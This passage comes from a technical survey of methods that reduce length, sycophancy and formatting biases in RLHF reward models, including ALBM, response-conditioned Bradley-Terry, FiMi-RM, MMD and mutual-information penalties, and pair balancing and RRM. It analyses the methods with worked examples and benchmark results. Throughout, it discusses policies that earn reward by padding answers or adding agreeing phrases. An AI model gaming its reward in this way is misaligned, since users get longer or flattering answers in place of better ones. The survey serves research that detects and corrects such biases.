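Batch size could explain some of this variation. Even if the true correlation is zero, a batch of 16 responses will show a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, so the loss is mostly noise. With 128 responses, it is about 0.07. The original paper used batches of 128, and so did *RRM* (2024) when training ODIN for comparison, to keep the correlation stable. Zhao and colleagues report a batch size of 16 for all their reward models.

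### Restoring length where the prompt calls for it

ODIN removes the length head for every prompt, although some questions call for long answers. Bu and colleagues expect people to want a detailed answer when they ask for something to be explained "like I'm five", but a direct one when they ask what makes garlic spicy.

Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps the length head and adds a third head that reads only the prompt. This head produces a weight that determines how much length counts:

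reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

Suppose a short answer has a quality score of 1.2 and a length score of 0.4, while a longer one scores 1.0 on both. If the reward is the quality score plus 0.1 times the length score, the short answer gets 1.24 and the longer one gets 1.10. Raising the weight on length to 0.6 changes the rewards to 1.44 and 1.60, so the longer answer now has the higher reward.

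The ranking loss applies to this combined reward, so the prompt head learns its weights from the preference labels. ALBM also keeps ODIN's correlation and orthogonality losses. It adds separate Bradley-Terry losses for the quality and length heads, so each must also predict the labels by itself. The extra heads increase the time to score a response by only 0.75%.

On WebGPT, the reward models compared as follows:

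| | Ordinary | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of length and reward | 0.51 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 62.2% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy when people chose the longer response | 80.6% | 54.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy when people chose the shorter response | 35.8% | 61.0% | 53.5% |

On WebGPT, ODIN overcorrects for length, at least as a predictor of human choices. It is more accurate when people chose the shorter response, although they chose the longer one more often. ALBM loses some of ODIN's accuracy when people chose the shorter response but gains more when they chose the longer one.

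ALBM's advantage over an uncorrected reward model is less consistent. Bu and colleagues repeated the test on two other datasets and with two other language models. ALBM was more accurate than ODIN in all four cases, but more accurate than the uncorrected model in only one. It also left more of the correlation with length in place, with values from 0.20 to 0.32.

In the policy comparison, ALBM won 37% of the time against the ordinary policy and lost 28%, and its answers averaged 228 in length. With about 100 prompts, a 9-point gap could easily be chance. The more encouraging results are that ALBM won with shorter answers and did no worse on prompts where people had chosen the shorter response.

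More seriously, the prompt head learns from the same labels as the rest of the model. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" whenever people chose the longer response, even if they chose it for its content. If raters reward padding on legal questions, the prompt head will learn a high weight for those questions and restore the bias. The researchers support ALBM by showing that its dependence on length across four online forums roughly matched the correlation between length and human ratings. This shows that the method follows human preferences about length, which helps only if those preferences are reasonable. A policy can also still earn reward by padding its answers to prompts with a high weight.

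### Comparing prompts instead of responses

An ordinary reward model may score a long answer higher even when the prompt asks for a short one. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) address this in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling* with comparisons that pair the same response with different prompts.

Take a 150-word answer about exercise. It follows an instruction to use fewer than 200 words and breaks an instruction to use fewer than 100. The reward model should therefore give the answer a higher score with the first prompt than with the second:

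P(prompt 1 preferred to prompt 2) = σ(r(prompt 1, answer) − r(prompt 2, answer))

Both sides of each comparison have the same answer, so its length, style and content can't predict the label by themselves. The reward model can get the comparison right only by relating the answer's length to the instruction. These comparisons also constrain how scores for different prompts relate to each other, which ordinary preference pairs don't.

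Cai and colleagues call the result the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT). They use it to train reward models (Rc-RM) and, through DPO, policies directly (Rc-DPO). In experiments with several language models and datasets, they report less length bias and better compliance with length instructions than with earlier methods, including ODIN.

The method teaches compliance with instructions more directly than it reduces the general preference for long answers. A comparison between prompts doesn't show which of two answers is better, so the reward model still has to learn quality from preferences between responses, where length and quality remain mixed. Learning that a 150-word answer breaks a 100-word limit also doesn't determine how the reward model should score answers when the prompt sets no limit. Training may teach the network to treat length as something the prompt specifies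 and so weaken its general preference for long answers, but the mathematics of the comparison doesn't guarantee this effect, so it has to be tested empirically.

The method suits length because a developer can write a length instruction automatically and check whether an answer follows it. The number of bullet points would work the same way. Flattery would be harder because the developer would need a reliable judge of whether each answer complied.

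### Fitting a curve to the bias

ODIN's correlation loss measures how well a straight line predicts the quality score from length. Suppose the quality head scores the four responses in the earlier batch 0, 1, 1 and 0. The correlation and rank correlation with length are both zero, yet length completely determines the score. A policy trained on this reward would learn to write answers of 200 to 300 tokens regardless of the question.

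Zhao and colleagues deal with such curves in a method called FiMi-RM, which has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased.
2. Train a small network that sees only a response's length and predicts its reward. The loss is the negative of the correlation between prediction and reward, so the network can learn any curve that follows the reward's rise and fall.
3. Continue training the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and the curve. Every eight steps, switch between training the reward model and refitting the curve.

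The switching matters because the reward model could otherwise avoid the penalty by changing the shape of its bias. If the reward model begins to favour medium-length answers, the small network can fit the new curve, and the penalty then applies to the new bias.

In their experiments, the reward rose almost linearly with length up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off, declining slightly in some cases. A fixed penalty per token would have overcorrected among the longer answers. Huang and colleagues' local regression can also fit such a curve, but it corrects the scores after training and can't change what the network has learned. The fitted curves cover answers of up to about 300 tokens, so we can infer little from them about the much longer answers that current assistants often write.

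Zhao and colleagues trained the reward models on 30,000 human preference pairs. In the test data, people chose the longer response in 58% of pairs. We can again combine this with the reported accuracies to estimate how often each reward model scored the longer response higher:

| Language model | People | Ordinary | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 65% | 63% | 57% |
| Gemma2-9B | 58% | 69% | 63% | 54% |

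FiMi-RM came closest to the human rate for both language models. Compared with the ordinary reward model, its overall accuracy was 0.4 points lower for Qwen and 0.9 points higher for Gemma.

The researchers then used the reward models for best-of-8 selection and to relabel 8,000 preference pairs for DPO. The win rates below are length-controlled and measured against the starting model:

| Test | Ordinary | ODIN | FiMi-RM | Average tokens, ordinary → FiMi-RM |
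|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, Qwen | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.6% | 148 → 125 |
| Best-of-8, Gemma | 62.9% | 63.5% | 66.7% | 179 → 123 |
| DPO, Qwen | 58.6% | 58.9% | 62.2% | 254 → 174 |
| DPO, Gemma | 57.4% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 267 → 189 |

The smaller gaps between ODIN and FiMi-RM may be noise, since the benchmark has only 805 prompts. The raw win rates are better evidence against overcorrection than the length-controlled ones. With DPO on Qwen, the raw rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3% even though the answers became about a third shorter, so GPT-4 preferred them despite any bias towards longer answers. Scores on MT-Bench (multi-turn conversation) and IFEval (instruction following) also improved for both language models. Zhao and colleagues didn't test PPO, citing the resources it needs and its sensitivity to settings. Best-of-8 is mild selection, and their DPO runs used a fixed set of responses,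 so neither had much chance of exposing new weaknesses in the reward.

FiMi-RM improves the shape of the correction but does not determine how much of the reward for length is bias. As with regression, the fitted curve includes any real quality advantage of longer answers, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation with length may not be zero. The method also fits one curve for all prompts, and its penalty covers only dependence that the curve captures. If length affected the spread of the rewards but not their average, the curve would not capture it. Some of the causal methods in the next section penalise statistical dependence more generally.

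## Causal reward models that are penalised for depending on the attribute

A developer can penalise the reward model for any statistical dependence between its scores and the attribute, rather than fit a curve to the bias. Papers often call these reward models causal because the argument for the penalty starts from a diagram of what causes what in the preference data.

### The causal diagram

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a diagram with four variables: the prompt and response together (T), a spurious factor such as length (Z), the true reward (R) and the rater's label (L). The text determines the true reward, which influences the label. Length influences the text, and a separate arrow from length to the label represents raters who favour long answers regardless of content.

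Most of the theory comes from text classification, where *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) divided a text into three parts. In an answer about exercise, for example, the accuracy of the main claim doesn't depend on the answer's length. The extra examples depend on length and affect which answer a rater chooses. Filler such as "it is also worth noting that" depends on length too, but doesn't affect the choice. Wang and colleagues want the reward to use only the part that length doesn't influence, so it would ignore the extra examples as well as the filler.

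### Counterfactual invariance and independence

A reward model is counterfactually invariant to length if an answer would get the same score had only its length been different:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here T(z) is the prompt and response we would have seen if the spurious factor had been z and nothing else had changed.

Training for this directly requires counterfactual pairs, which an ordinary preference dataset doesn't contain. The dataset may have a 100-word answer but not the same answer in 50 words, and Wang and colleagues consider the second version very hard to create.

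Veitch and colleagues derived a condition that developers can check on ordinary data. An invariant score uses only the part of the text that length doesn't influence. If that part is also statistically unrelated to length in the data, short and long answers have the same distribution of scores. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise differences between these distributions. They describe the penalty as acting on the network's internal representation, but their printed loss function applies it to the reward, which is a weaker requirement.

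Independence doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Prompt | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | 0 | 1 |
| Factual question | 1 | 0 |

If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, half of the short answers and half of the long answers score 1, and the rest score 0. The scores are independent of length, yet changing the length of any answer changes its score by 1. A policy trained on this reward would learn to pad its explanations. The condition allows this because it constrains only the distribution of scores over many texts, while invariance requires each text's score to stay the same when its length changes.

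### Computing the maximum mean discrepancy

To compare two distributions of scores, Wang and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of any function of the score, within a chosen class of smooth functions. A kernel k(a, b), which measures how similar two scores are, defines the class and gives a simple formula for the squared discrepancy:

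MMD² = average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 × average k between the groups

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2). It equals 1 for identical scores, 0.61 for scores 1 apart and 0.14 for scores 2 apart.

Suppose two short answers score 0 and 2, and two long answers both score 1. Comparing each short answer with itself and with the other gives similarities of 1, 1, 0.14 and 0.14, which average 0.57. Within the long group every similarity is 1, and between the groups every similarity is 0.61, so

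MMD² = 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35

The average score is 1 in both groups, so neither ODIN's correlation loss nor Zhao and colleagues' curve would register the difference. The next table compares this case with two others:

| Short answers' scores | Long answers' scores | Correlation with length group | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |

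Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues sort responses into 10, 20 or 30 bins by length and add up the discrepancies between all pairs of bins:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ × sum of MMD over pairs of bins

Thirty bins form 435 pairs of bins. A batch of 128 preference pairs puts only about nine responses in each bin, so the individual estimates are noisy. The bins also mix responses to different prompts, so the network could lower the penalty by shifting all the scores for a prompt, as with ODIN.

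### Penalising chosen and rejected responses separately

Wang and colleagues also test a conditional penalty, which compares long with short answers among the chosen answers and, separately, among the rejected ones. Suppose raters chose 70% of the long answers and 30% of the short ones, and the reward model gives 1 to every chosen answer and 0 to every rejected one. Long answers average 0.7 and short ones 0.3, so the unconditional penalty is positive. The conditional penalty is zero, because answers with the same label score the same at any length. It therefore preserves the reward for length whether the longer answers really were better or the raters were biased.

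According to Veitch and colleagues, the right penalty depends on how the data arose:

- The unconditional penalty suits data in which the text causes the label, and a common cause links the attribute to the label.
- The conditional penalty suits data in which the label causes the text, as when a film critic settles on a star rating and writes a review to match. It also suits data in which the text causes the label but someone selected the examples in a way that linked label and attribute. In that case there must be no common cause, and the attribute must carry no useful information about the label.

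Raters read an answer before labelling it, so ordinary preference data seem to call for the unconditional penalty unless the developer filtered the pairs. Wang and colleagues justify trying the conditional penalty on the practical grounds that developers mostly care whether a model can produce the kind of response people choose.

Choosing the wrong penalty can make a model more sensitive to the spurious attribute. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a product's category from Amazon reviews, where the category influences the text. They swapped positive and negative adjectives, which shouldn't change the category. The conditional penalty made the predictions less sensitive to the swap, but the unconditional penalty made them more sensitive. In a test with an artificial marker attached to common words, changing the marker flipped 1.4% of predictions under the best conditional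 penalty and 2.8% under the best unconditional one.

### Results on four kinds of bias

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with each penalty, then used PPO to train policies that started from Llama 3 8B.

To test sycophancy, the researchers used questions in which the user suggests the correct answer but is unsure of it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary reward, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The conditional penalty is the better choice in theory here, because the phrase was placed according to the label.

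The measure makes the improvement hard to interpret. If a policy used the phrase in 97% of its responses to every prompt, all 50 responses would contain it on only about 22% of prompts. The 19.8% figure could therefore mean that the phrase had become rare on most prompts, or that it was still in nearly every response. The user was also right in every prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the policy stopped agreeing with mistakes.

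The length experiment tested the uncorrected reward more fairly. The researchers trained 60 policies with causal rewards, varying the number of bins, λ and the KL penalty, and compared them with 56 policies trained on the ordinary reward, many with a fixed length penalty. Policies trained with either causal version did better than the ordinary ones when each was compared with the starting model. When the reward models ranked 50 answers to each prompt, a larger λ moved shorter answers up the ranking. This confirms that the causal models' penalty reduced their preference for length, but it doesn't show which λ would be too large.

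The test of concept bias used reviews from Yelp, IMDB and Amazon. The researchers arranged the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. A model could therefore learn to label any review that mentions food as positive. The table shows results averaged over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy (in %) is for reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average size of a score that is zero when the concept doesn't affect the prediction.

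| | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: unconditional | Accuracy: conditional | Bias: ordinary | Bias: unconditional | Bias: conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 | 97.7 | 98.6 | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |
| Amazon | 67.0 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty always gave the lowest average bias, but it lowered accuracy on IMDB by 16 points. A classifier that guesses at random also has little bias, so the bias of 6.2 is not impressive. The penalty's λ was 0.3 for IMDB and 0.1 for the other two datasets, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off to future work.

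The large gains on Yelp are puzzling. The concept appears in the review, which is the same for both answers, "positive" and "negative". A biased reward model could score "positive" 1 and "negative" 0 for every food review, and score the correct answer 1 and the wrong answer 0 for other reviews. Half of the scores would be 1 in both groups, so the unconditional penalty would be zero. Telling positive from negative reviews is also easy for a model of this size, so an accuracy of 70% suggests that the ordinary training run had other problems, and the comparison may overstate the benefit of the penalties.

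For discrimination, the researchers selected 35,567 examples that contained demographic keywords and sorted them into 60 groups by combination of age, gender and race. They then asked the policies to make decisions such as who should get a kidney transplant. The average measured effect of demographics on the decisions fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. But when names alone indicated a person's gender, the effect of gender rose from 0.181 to 0.264 under the conditional penalty. Some keywords, such as "white", "old" and "native", also have other meanings, so the groups measure demographics imprecisely.

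### Limiting mutual information

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose a related method called DIR. It uses mutual information (I), which measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another and is zero only when the two are independent. The objective is to

maximise: I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ × I(predicted preference; attribute)

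Correlation can miss dependence of this kind. In the previous section's example, answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens scored 0, 1, 1 and 0. The correlation is zero, but the mutual information is 1 bit.

Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so DIR uses bounds. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss raises a lower bound on the first term. For the second, a small classifier estimates an upper bound, and each training step works as follows:

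1. Record whether the chosen response in each pair is longer than the rejected one.
2. Train the classifier to predict this from the difference between the two responses' activations.
3. Train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty. The penalty is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the pair's own attribute, minus the average log-probability it gives to the attributes of all pairs in the batch.

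Suppose the chosen response is longer in half of the pairs, and the classifier gives the correct attribute a probability of 90% every time. The penalty is ln 0.9 − (ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) / 2 = 1.10. If the activations reveal nothing and the classifier can only say 50%, the penalty is zero. (The paper prints this loss with the opposite sign, which would reward the network for revealing the attribute and is presumably a slip.)

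DIR compares responses to the same prompt, so shifting all the scores for a prompt can't lower its penalty. But reducing length to "longer" or "shorter" loses some of the generality of mutual information. In the four-answer example, the 200-token answer beats the 100-token one and the 300-token answer beats the 400-token one. Overall, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter, so DIR's classifier could miss this pattern, which an MMD penalty on length bins would detect.

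### DIR on length, sycophancy and formatting

In the length experiment, Li and colleagues trained their reward model on 80,000 preference pairs and used it to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with PPO. The table compares their reward model with a public Skywork reward model, the product of experts and ALBM. The correlation column shows the correlation between length and reward on RM-Bench, and the other columns describe the trained policies.

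| Reward model | Correlation | Average on nine benchmarks | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval | Average tokens, ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.498 | 63.3% | 13.2% | 692 |
| Product of experts | 0.516 | 63.1% | 11.4% | 676 |
| ALBM | 0.560 | 63.9% | 10.6% | 722 |
| DIR | 0.468 | 66.2% | 19.7% | 679 |

The researchers' ordinary reward model had a correlation of 0.533, so DIR removed only a small part of it. We can't tell how much of the rest is bias, because the correlation is pooled. The chosen responses in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

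The policy results are better, though the benchmark average overstates them. DIR raised the starting model's average of 62.8% by 3.4 points, but most of that gain came from one quiz benchmark, TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so it may have changed how the policy presents its answers. The average gain on the other eight benchmarks was 0.9 points. DIR's lead on AlpacaEval is stronger evidence of improvement, and its answers on ArenaHard were 10% shorter than the starting model's.

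Raising λ from 1 to 10 overcorrected. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on the hard part of RM-Bench but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy part, where the better response has the more elaborate style. The total improved slightly, so a developer who looked only at it would have chosen the stronger penalty. Accuracy on RewardBench dropped substantially.

To study sycophancy, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one response in some of the training pairs. In the hardest setting, 80% of the pairs had the phrase, and the chosen response had it in 70% of those. Adding the phrase to the worse response in the test pairs lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%, and DIR's from 87.2% to 86.2%. InfoRM, which compresses the representation without naming an attribute, reached 84.0% on the altered pairs, so most of DIR's improvement over the ordinary model didn't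 require naming the phrase.

The results are less clear-cut when the phrase was usually in the rejected response. In one such setting, with 40% of pairs affected, adding the phrase to the worse response raised DIR's accuracy from 87.4% to 93.9%. An invariant reward model's accuracy would not have changed. DIR seems to have penalised the phrase, and more strongly than the ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.9%.

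To test formatting bias, the researchers added pairs in which a bold or list version beat an otherwise identical plain one. These pairs made up about 2% of the data, but the ordinary reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR brought both close to 50%. Deleting the added pairs did too, though that model was less accurate on RewardBench. Deletion isn't an option with real preference data, where the biased examples don't come in a separate batch.

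DIR can also penalise two attributes at once, with a classifier for each. When 40% of pairs contained the added phrase, usually in the chosen response, the sycophancy penalty alone raised accuracy on pairs with the phrase from 82.6% to 88.6%. Adding a length penalty reduced it to 84.4%, undoing most of that gain, although the combined model had the highest overall accuracy on RM-Bench.

### What the word "causal" adds

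Both penalties use only observed responses, and a developer could compute them without drawing a causal diagram. The diagram adds a reason to expect that removing the reward's dependence on length will leave its dependence on quality intact. That reason fails if something else makes answers both longer and better, as when knowledgeable writers, who may give more accurate answers, also write longer ones.

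The perfect reward model r = q is already counterfactually invariant, because padding an answer doesn't change its score. But if quality q and length L have a correlation of 0.5, its scores are still correlated with length, and the unconditional penalty pushes the model away from them. If q and L follow a joint normal distribution, the only weighted sums of the two that are independent of length are multiples of q − 0.5L, the same overcorrected reward that regression produces. Invariance requires independence only if the causal diagram rules out common causes of quality and length. Veitch and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory and say that when such causes exist, the penalty discards more information than it should.

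Even if the causal diagram is correct, invariance is the wrong goal when greater length makes an answer better. The extra correct points in a longer answer belong to the part of the text that length influences, so a perfectly invariant reward model ignores them. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. An invariant predictor ignores that detail, even if it would be useful wherever the predictor is used.

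A developer can't determine from preference data alone which causal diagram is right. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a different one, which splits the network's representation into factors that determine the true reward and factors, such as length, that don't affect it. That assumption rules out the case of the longer answer with more correct points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, contrast the assumptions that reliable generalisation requires with how developers usually collect preferences, and list confounding by user characteristics among the problems.

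A developer can check the outcome with counterfactual pairs. If padding an answer still changes its score, the independence penalty hasn't made the reward model invariant to length. If adding a correct point no longer raises the score, the penalty has removed some of the model's sensitivity to quality. Li and colleagues run the first kind of check for sycophancy and formatting, since their tests change only a phrase or the layout. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues report how much an answer's score changes when it is padded.

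## Changing the training pairs so that the attribute no longer predicts the label

The causal penalties in the previous section change the training loss, but a developer can instead keep the ordinary loss and change the preference pairs. If the longer response won exactly half the time in the training data, length alone would not predict the label.

### Balancing the pairs by length

The simplest way to stop an attribute from predicting the label is to delete pairs. To do this for length, Singhal and colleagues group pairs by how much the two responses differ in length, in bins of 10 tokens, and randomly delete pairs from each bin until the chosen response is longer as often as it is shorter. For example, if the chosen response is about 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 400, they keep a random 400 of the 500.

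They compared balancing with two other changes to the data. One keeps only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half of the total, in case the easy pairs were the ones teaching it to rely on length. The other, random pairing, adds new pairs in which a rejected response to its own prompt beats a chosen response to a different prompt. Each cell shows the reward model's accuracy, followed by the within-prompt correlation of length and reward:

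| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Random pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation with length and nearly all of the accuracy above chance. The balanced model was right 52.6% of the time, while always choosing the longer response would have been right 55.7% of the time. The loss of data probably isn't the main cause of the drop in accuracy, since deleting little more than a tenth of the pairs can correct an imbalance of that size. The ordinary reward model seems to have learned little from WebGPT except length.

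On RLCD, accuracy fell by 7 points and the correlation with length hardly changed. After balancing, length alone no longer predicts the label, but a reward model can still learn features that accompany length in the policy's answers. Some of those features may reflect real quality, so the remaining correlation of 0.62 may not all be bias.

Balancing did work on Stack. The policy trained on the balanced reward wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy, and won 57% of comparisons against it. On RLCD, the corresponding policy won only 44%.

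Random pairing was the only change that didn't reduce accuracy on any dataset, and it cut the correlations by about a third to a half. Singhal and colleagues didn't design it to target length, but it does so indirectly because chosen responses tend to be longer and each new pair uses one as the rejected response.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM*, a paper from Google DeepMind, turns this kind of pairing into a full method. For each preference pair, the developer draws two more pairs at random from the dataset, which makes six responses in all. Under the first prompt, these six form 15 pairs, of which one is the original. The other 14 are new, and their labels need no rater:

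- If only one of the two responses was written for the prompt, that response wins.
- If neither was written for the prompt, the label is a tie.

Take the question about the health benefits of exercise, with a chosen response E+ and a rejected response E−. The two borrowed pairs answer questions about garlic (G+ and G−) and folding clothes (F+ and F−). The table shows the label for every pair under the exercise prompt:

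| | E− | G+ | G− | F+ | F− |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E+ | E+ wins (original) | E+ wins | E+ wins | E+ wins | E+ wins |
| E− | | E− wins | E− wins | E− wins | E− wins |
| G+ | | | tie | tie | tie |
| G− | | | | tie | tie |
| F+ | | | | | tie |

Eight of the new pairs train the reward model to score a relevant answer above an irrelevant one. The other six train it to score irrelevant answers equally, however they are written.

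Suppose that every chosen response in the dataset uses bold text and no rejected response does, so the bold response wins every original pair. Of the 15 pairs in the table, nine compare a bold response with a plain one. The bold response wins three of these, loses two and ties four. If a tie counts as half a win, the bold response wins 56% of the time, so bold text predicts the label much less well than in the original pairs.

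The same cancellation works for length, emojis and stock openings, and the developer doesn't have to name any of them. But it only works for context-free artifacts, which are properties of the responses that don't depend on the prompt.

### Biases that shuffling can leave in place

Whether a response agrees with the user depends on the prompt. A response that calls a film a masterpiece agrees with a user who praised the film, but if the prompt is about folding clothes, the same response is irrelevant and neither agrees nor disagrees. None of the 14 new pairs contains both an agreeing answer and a disagreeing one, so if the original labels favour agreement, the augmented data still will.

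Even a context-free artifact can survive if the reward model values it only in relevant answers. Suppose the model gives these scores:

| | Plain | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant answer | 4 | 5 |
| Irrelevant answer | 0 | 0 |

This model predicts an even split for every tie and gives a relevant answer at least a 98% chance of beating an irrelevant one, so it fits all the new pairs almost perfectly. Yet it still gives a bold answer a 73% chance of beating an equally good plain one. A policy writes mostly relevant answers, so the full bias would affect most of its outputs. *RRM* includes a proof that the new pairs remove the artifact's influence on the label, but the proof treats the artifact as acting independently of the prompt.

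The researchers tested whether networks learn such a rule in a simple case. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses and trained reward models with and without the new pairs. They then added the phrase to a random subset of a policy's answers and had each reward model select the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with the new pairs chose answers with the phrase less often. An emoji test gave a similar result. Both artifacts are context-free, so neither test provides evidence about agreement with the user.

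The researchers also filtered the new pairs, which may explain part of the effect. They trained an ordinary reward model, applied it to half of the new pairs, and kept those on which its predicted probability missed the label by at least 0.2. This removed pairs in which the relevant answer won easily and left those in which something about the irrelevant answer, such as its length, raised its score from the biased model. That would fit the lengths in the final dataset of 2.4 million pairs, where the chosen responses are on average shorter than the rejected ones. In the original 700,000 pairs, the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time.

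### RRM's accuracy and policies

The reward model in *RRM* reads both responses together and gives the probability that the first is better, instead of scoring each response separately. The researchers trained it from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and measured accuracy (in %) on RewardBench:

| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
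| With new pairs | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from Chat Hard, which, as noted earlier, favours almost any correction towards shorter answers. Errors in the Reasoning section rose from 5.4% to 9.4%. The researchers suggest that context-free artifacts matter less in maths and coding, but that would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline. Another possibility is that relevance now determines the label in most of the training pairs, which doesn't help the model distinguish a correct proof from a faulty one on the same topic.

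RRM doesn't always lower reasoning accuracy. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained RRM on a smaller dataset with three language models and two kinds of reward model. Reasoning accuracy rose in five of the six combinations and fell by 6 points in the other.

The policy results in *RRM* are stronger. The next table gives AlpacaEval win rates and average length in characters, with the original reward model first and the augmented one second:

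| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9% → 47.7% | 50.1% → 53.2% | 3,072 → 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | 40.5% → 62.8% | 57.6% → 63.0% | 2,992 → 1,770 |
| DPO | 33.5% → 52.5% | 41.1% → 43.3% | 2,416 → 1,723 |

The raw win rates rose even though the answers became much shorter and the judge favours long ones. ODIN, trained on the same data for comparison, reached a length-controlled rate of 48.3% with DPO but a raw rate of 37.1%. ODIN and RRM scored nearly the same on MT-Bench, at 8.39 and 8.31. Leaving out the ties barely changed any of these results.

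### Pairs that separate length from content

Shuffled responses differ in many ways at once, whereas *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* tries to change one thing at a time. The researchers sampled 50,000 preference pairs in which the chosen response was clearly longer, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses in two ways. Some rewrites keep the content but match the length of the other response in the pair, for instance by cutting filler. Others keep the length but make the content worse, for instance by removing details.

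They used the first kind to look for bias. Suppose a reference reward model scores A above a shorter response B, but scores B above A after A is cut to B's length. The original ranking was then due to length. The researchers call this a preference flip and count a pair as biased if more than half of its rewrites cause one. They found that 47% of the pairs were biased.

Here is how the training pairs follow from this, using the earlier example of a reward equal to quality plus 0.8 times length:

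| Response | Quality | Length | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the original winner | 1.0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| A′, A cut to B's length | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A″, A with worse content | 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |

A beats B, but A′ loses to B, so the pair is biased. The researchers added two training pairs, one with B better than A′ and one with A better than A″. They repeated this across the biased pairs, which gave about 412,000 training pairs.

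The two responses in each new pair have the same length, so the reward differences of 0.2 and 0.5 would be the same whether the model added 5 per unit of length or nothing. Such pairs therefore don't train a reward model to favor length, but they also don't directly reduce a length bonus it already has. Training on a tie between A and A′ would, because the loss would then be lowest when length had no effect on the reward.

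The results partly fit this analysis. The researchers tested the reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs. Training it further with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, left agreement almost unchanged at 24.8%. Retraining all the weights raised it to 49.3%, perhaps because this overwrote more of what the model had learned. The researchers attribute the difference to the limits of partial fine-tuning.

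An accuracy of 49.3% on this test is consistent with a model that ignores length, but also with one that guesses. On RewardBench, the original and corrected reward models all scored within 2 points of 50%. On RewardBench 2, the paper reports an average of 0.250 for the original model, but that model's five category scores average 0.293, which is higher than any corrected model's average. So there is little evidence that the corrected models learned to judge content better.

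The policies nevertheless improved. With PPO, replacing the original reward with the corrected one raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2% and the raw win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, while average length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. It is hard to explain how a near-random reward model produced a better policy. The corrected model may score the policy's own answers more accurately than the benchmark's, or most of the benefit may come from no longer rewarding padding. Training a policy on the original reward with a fixed length penalty would help to distinguish these explanations.

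### Naming quality instead of the bias

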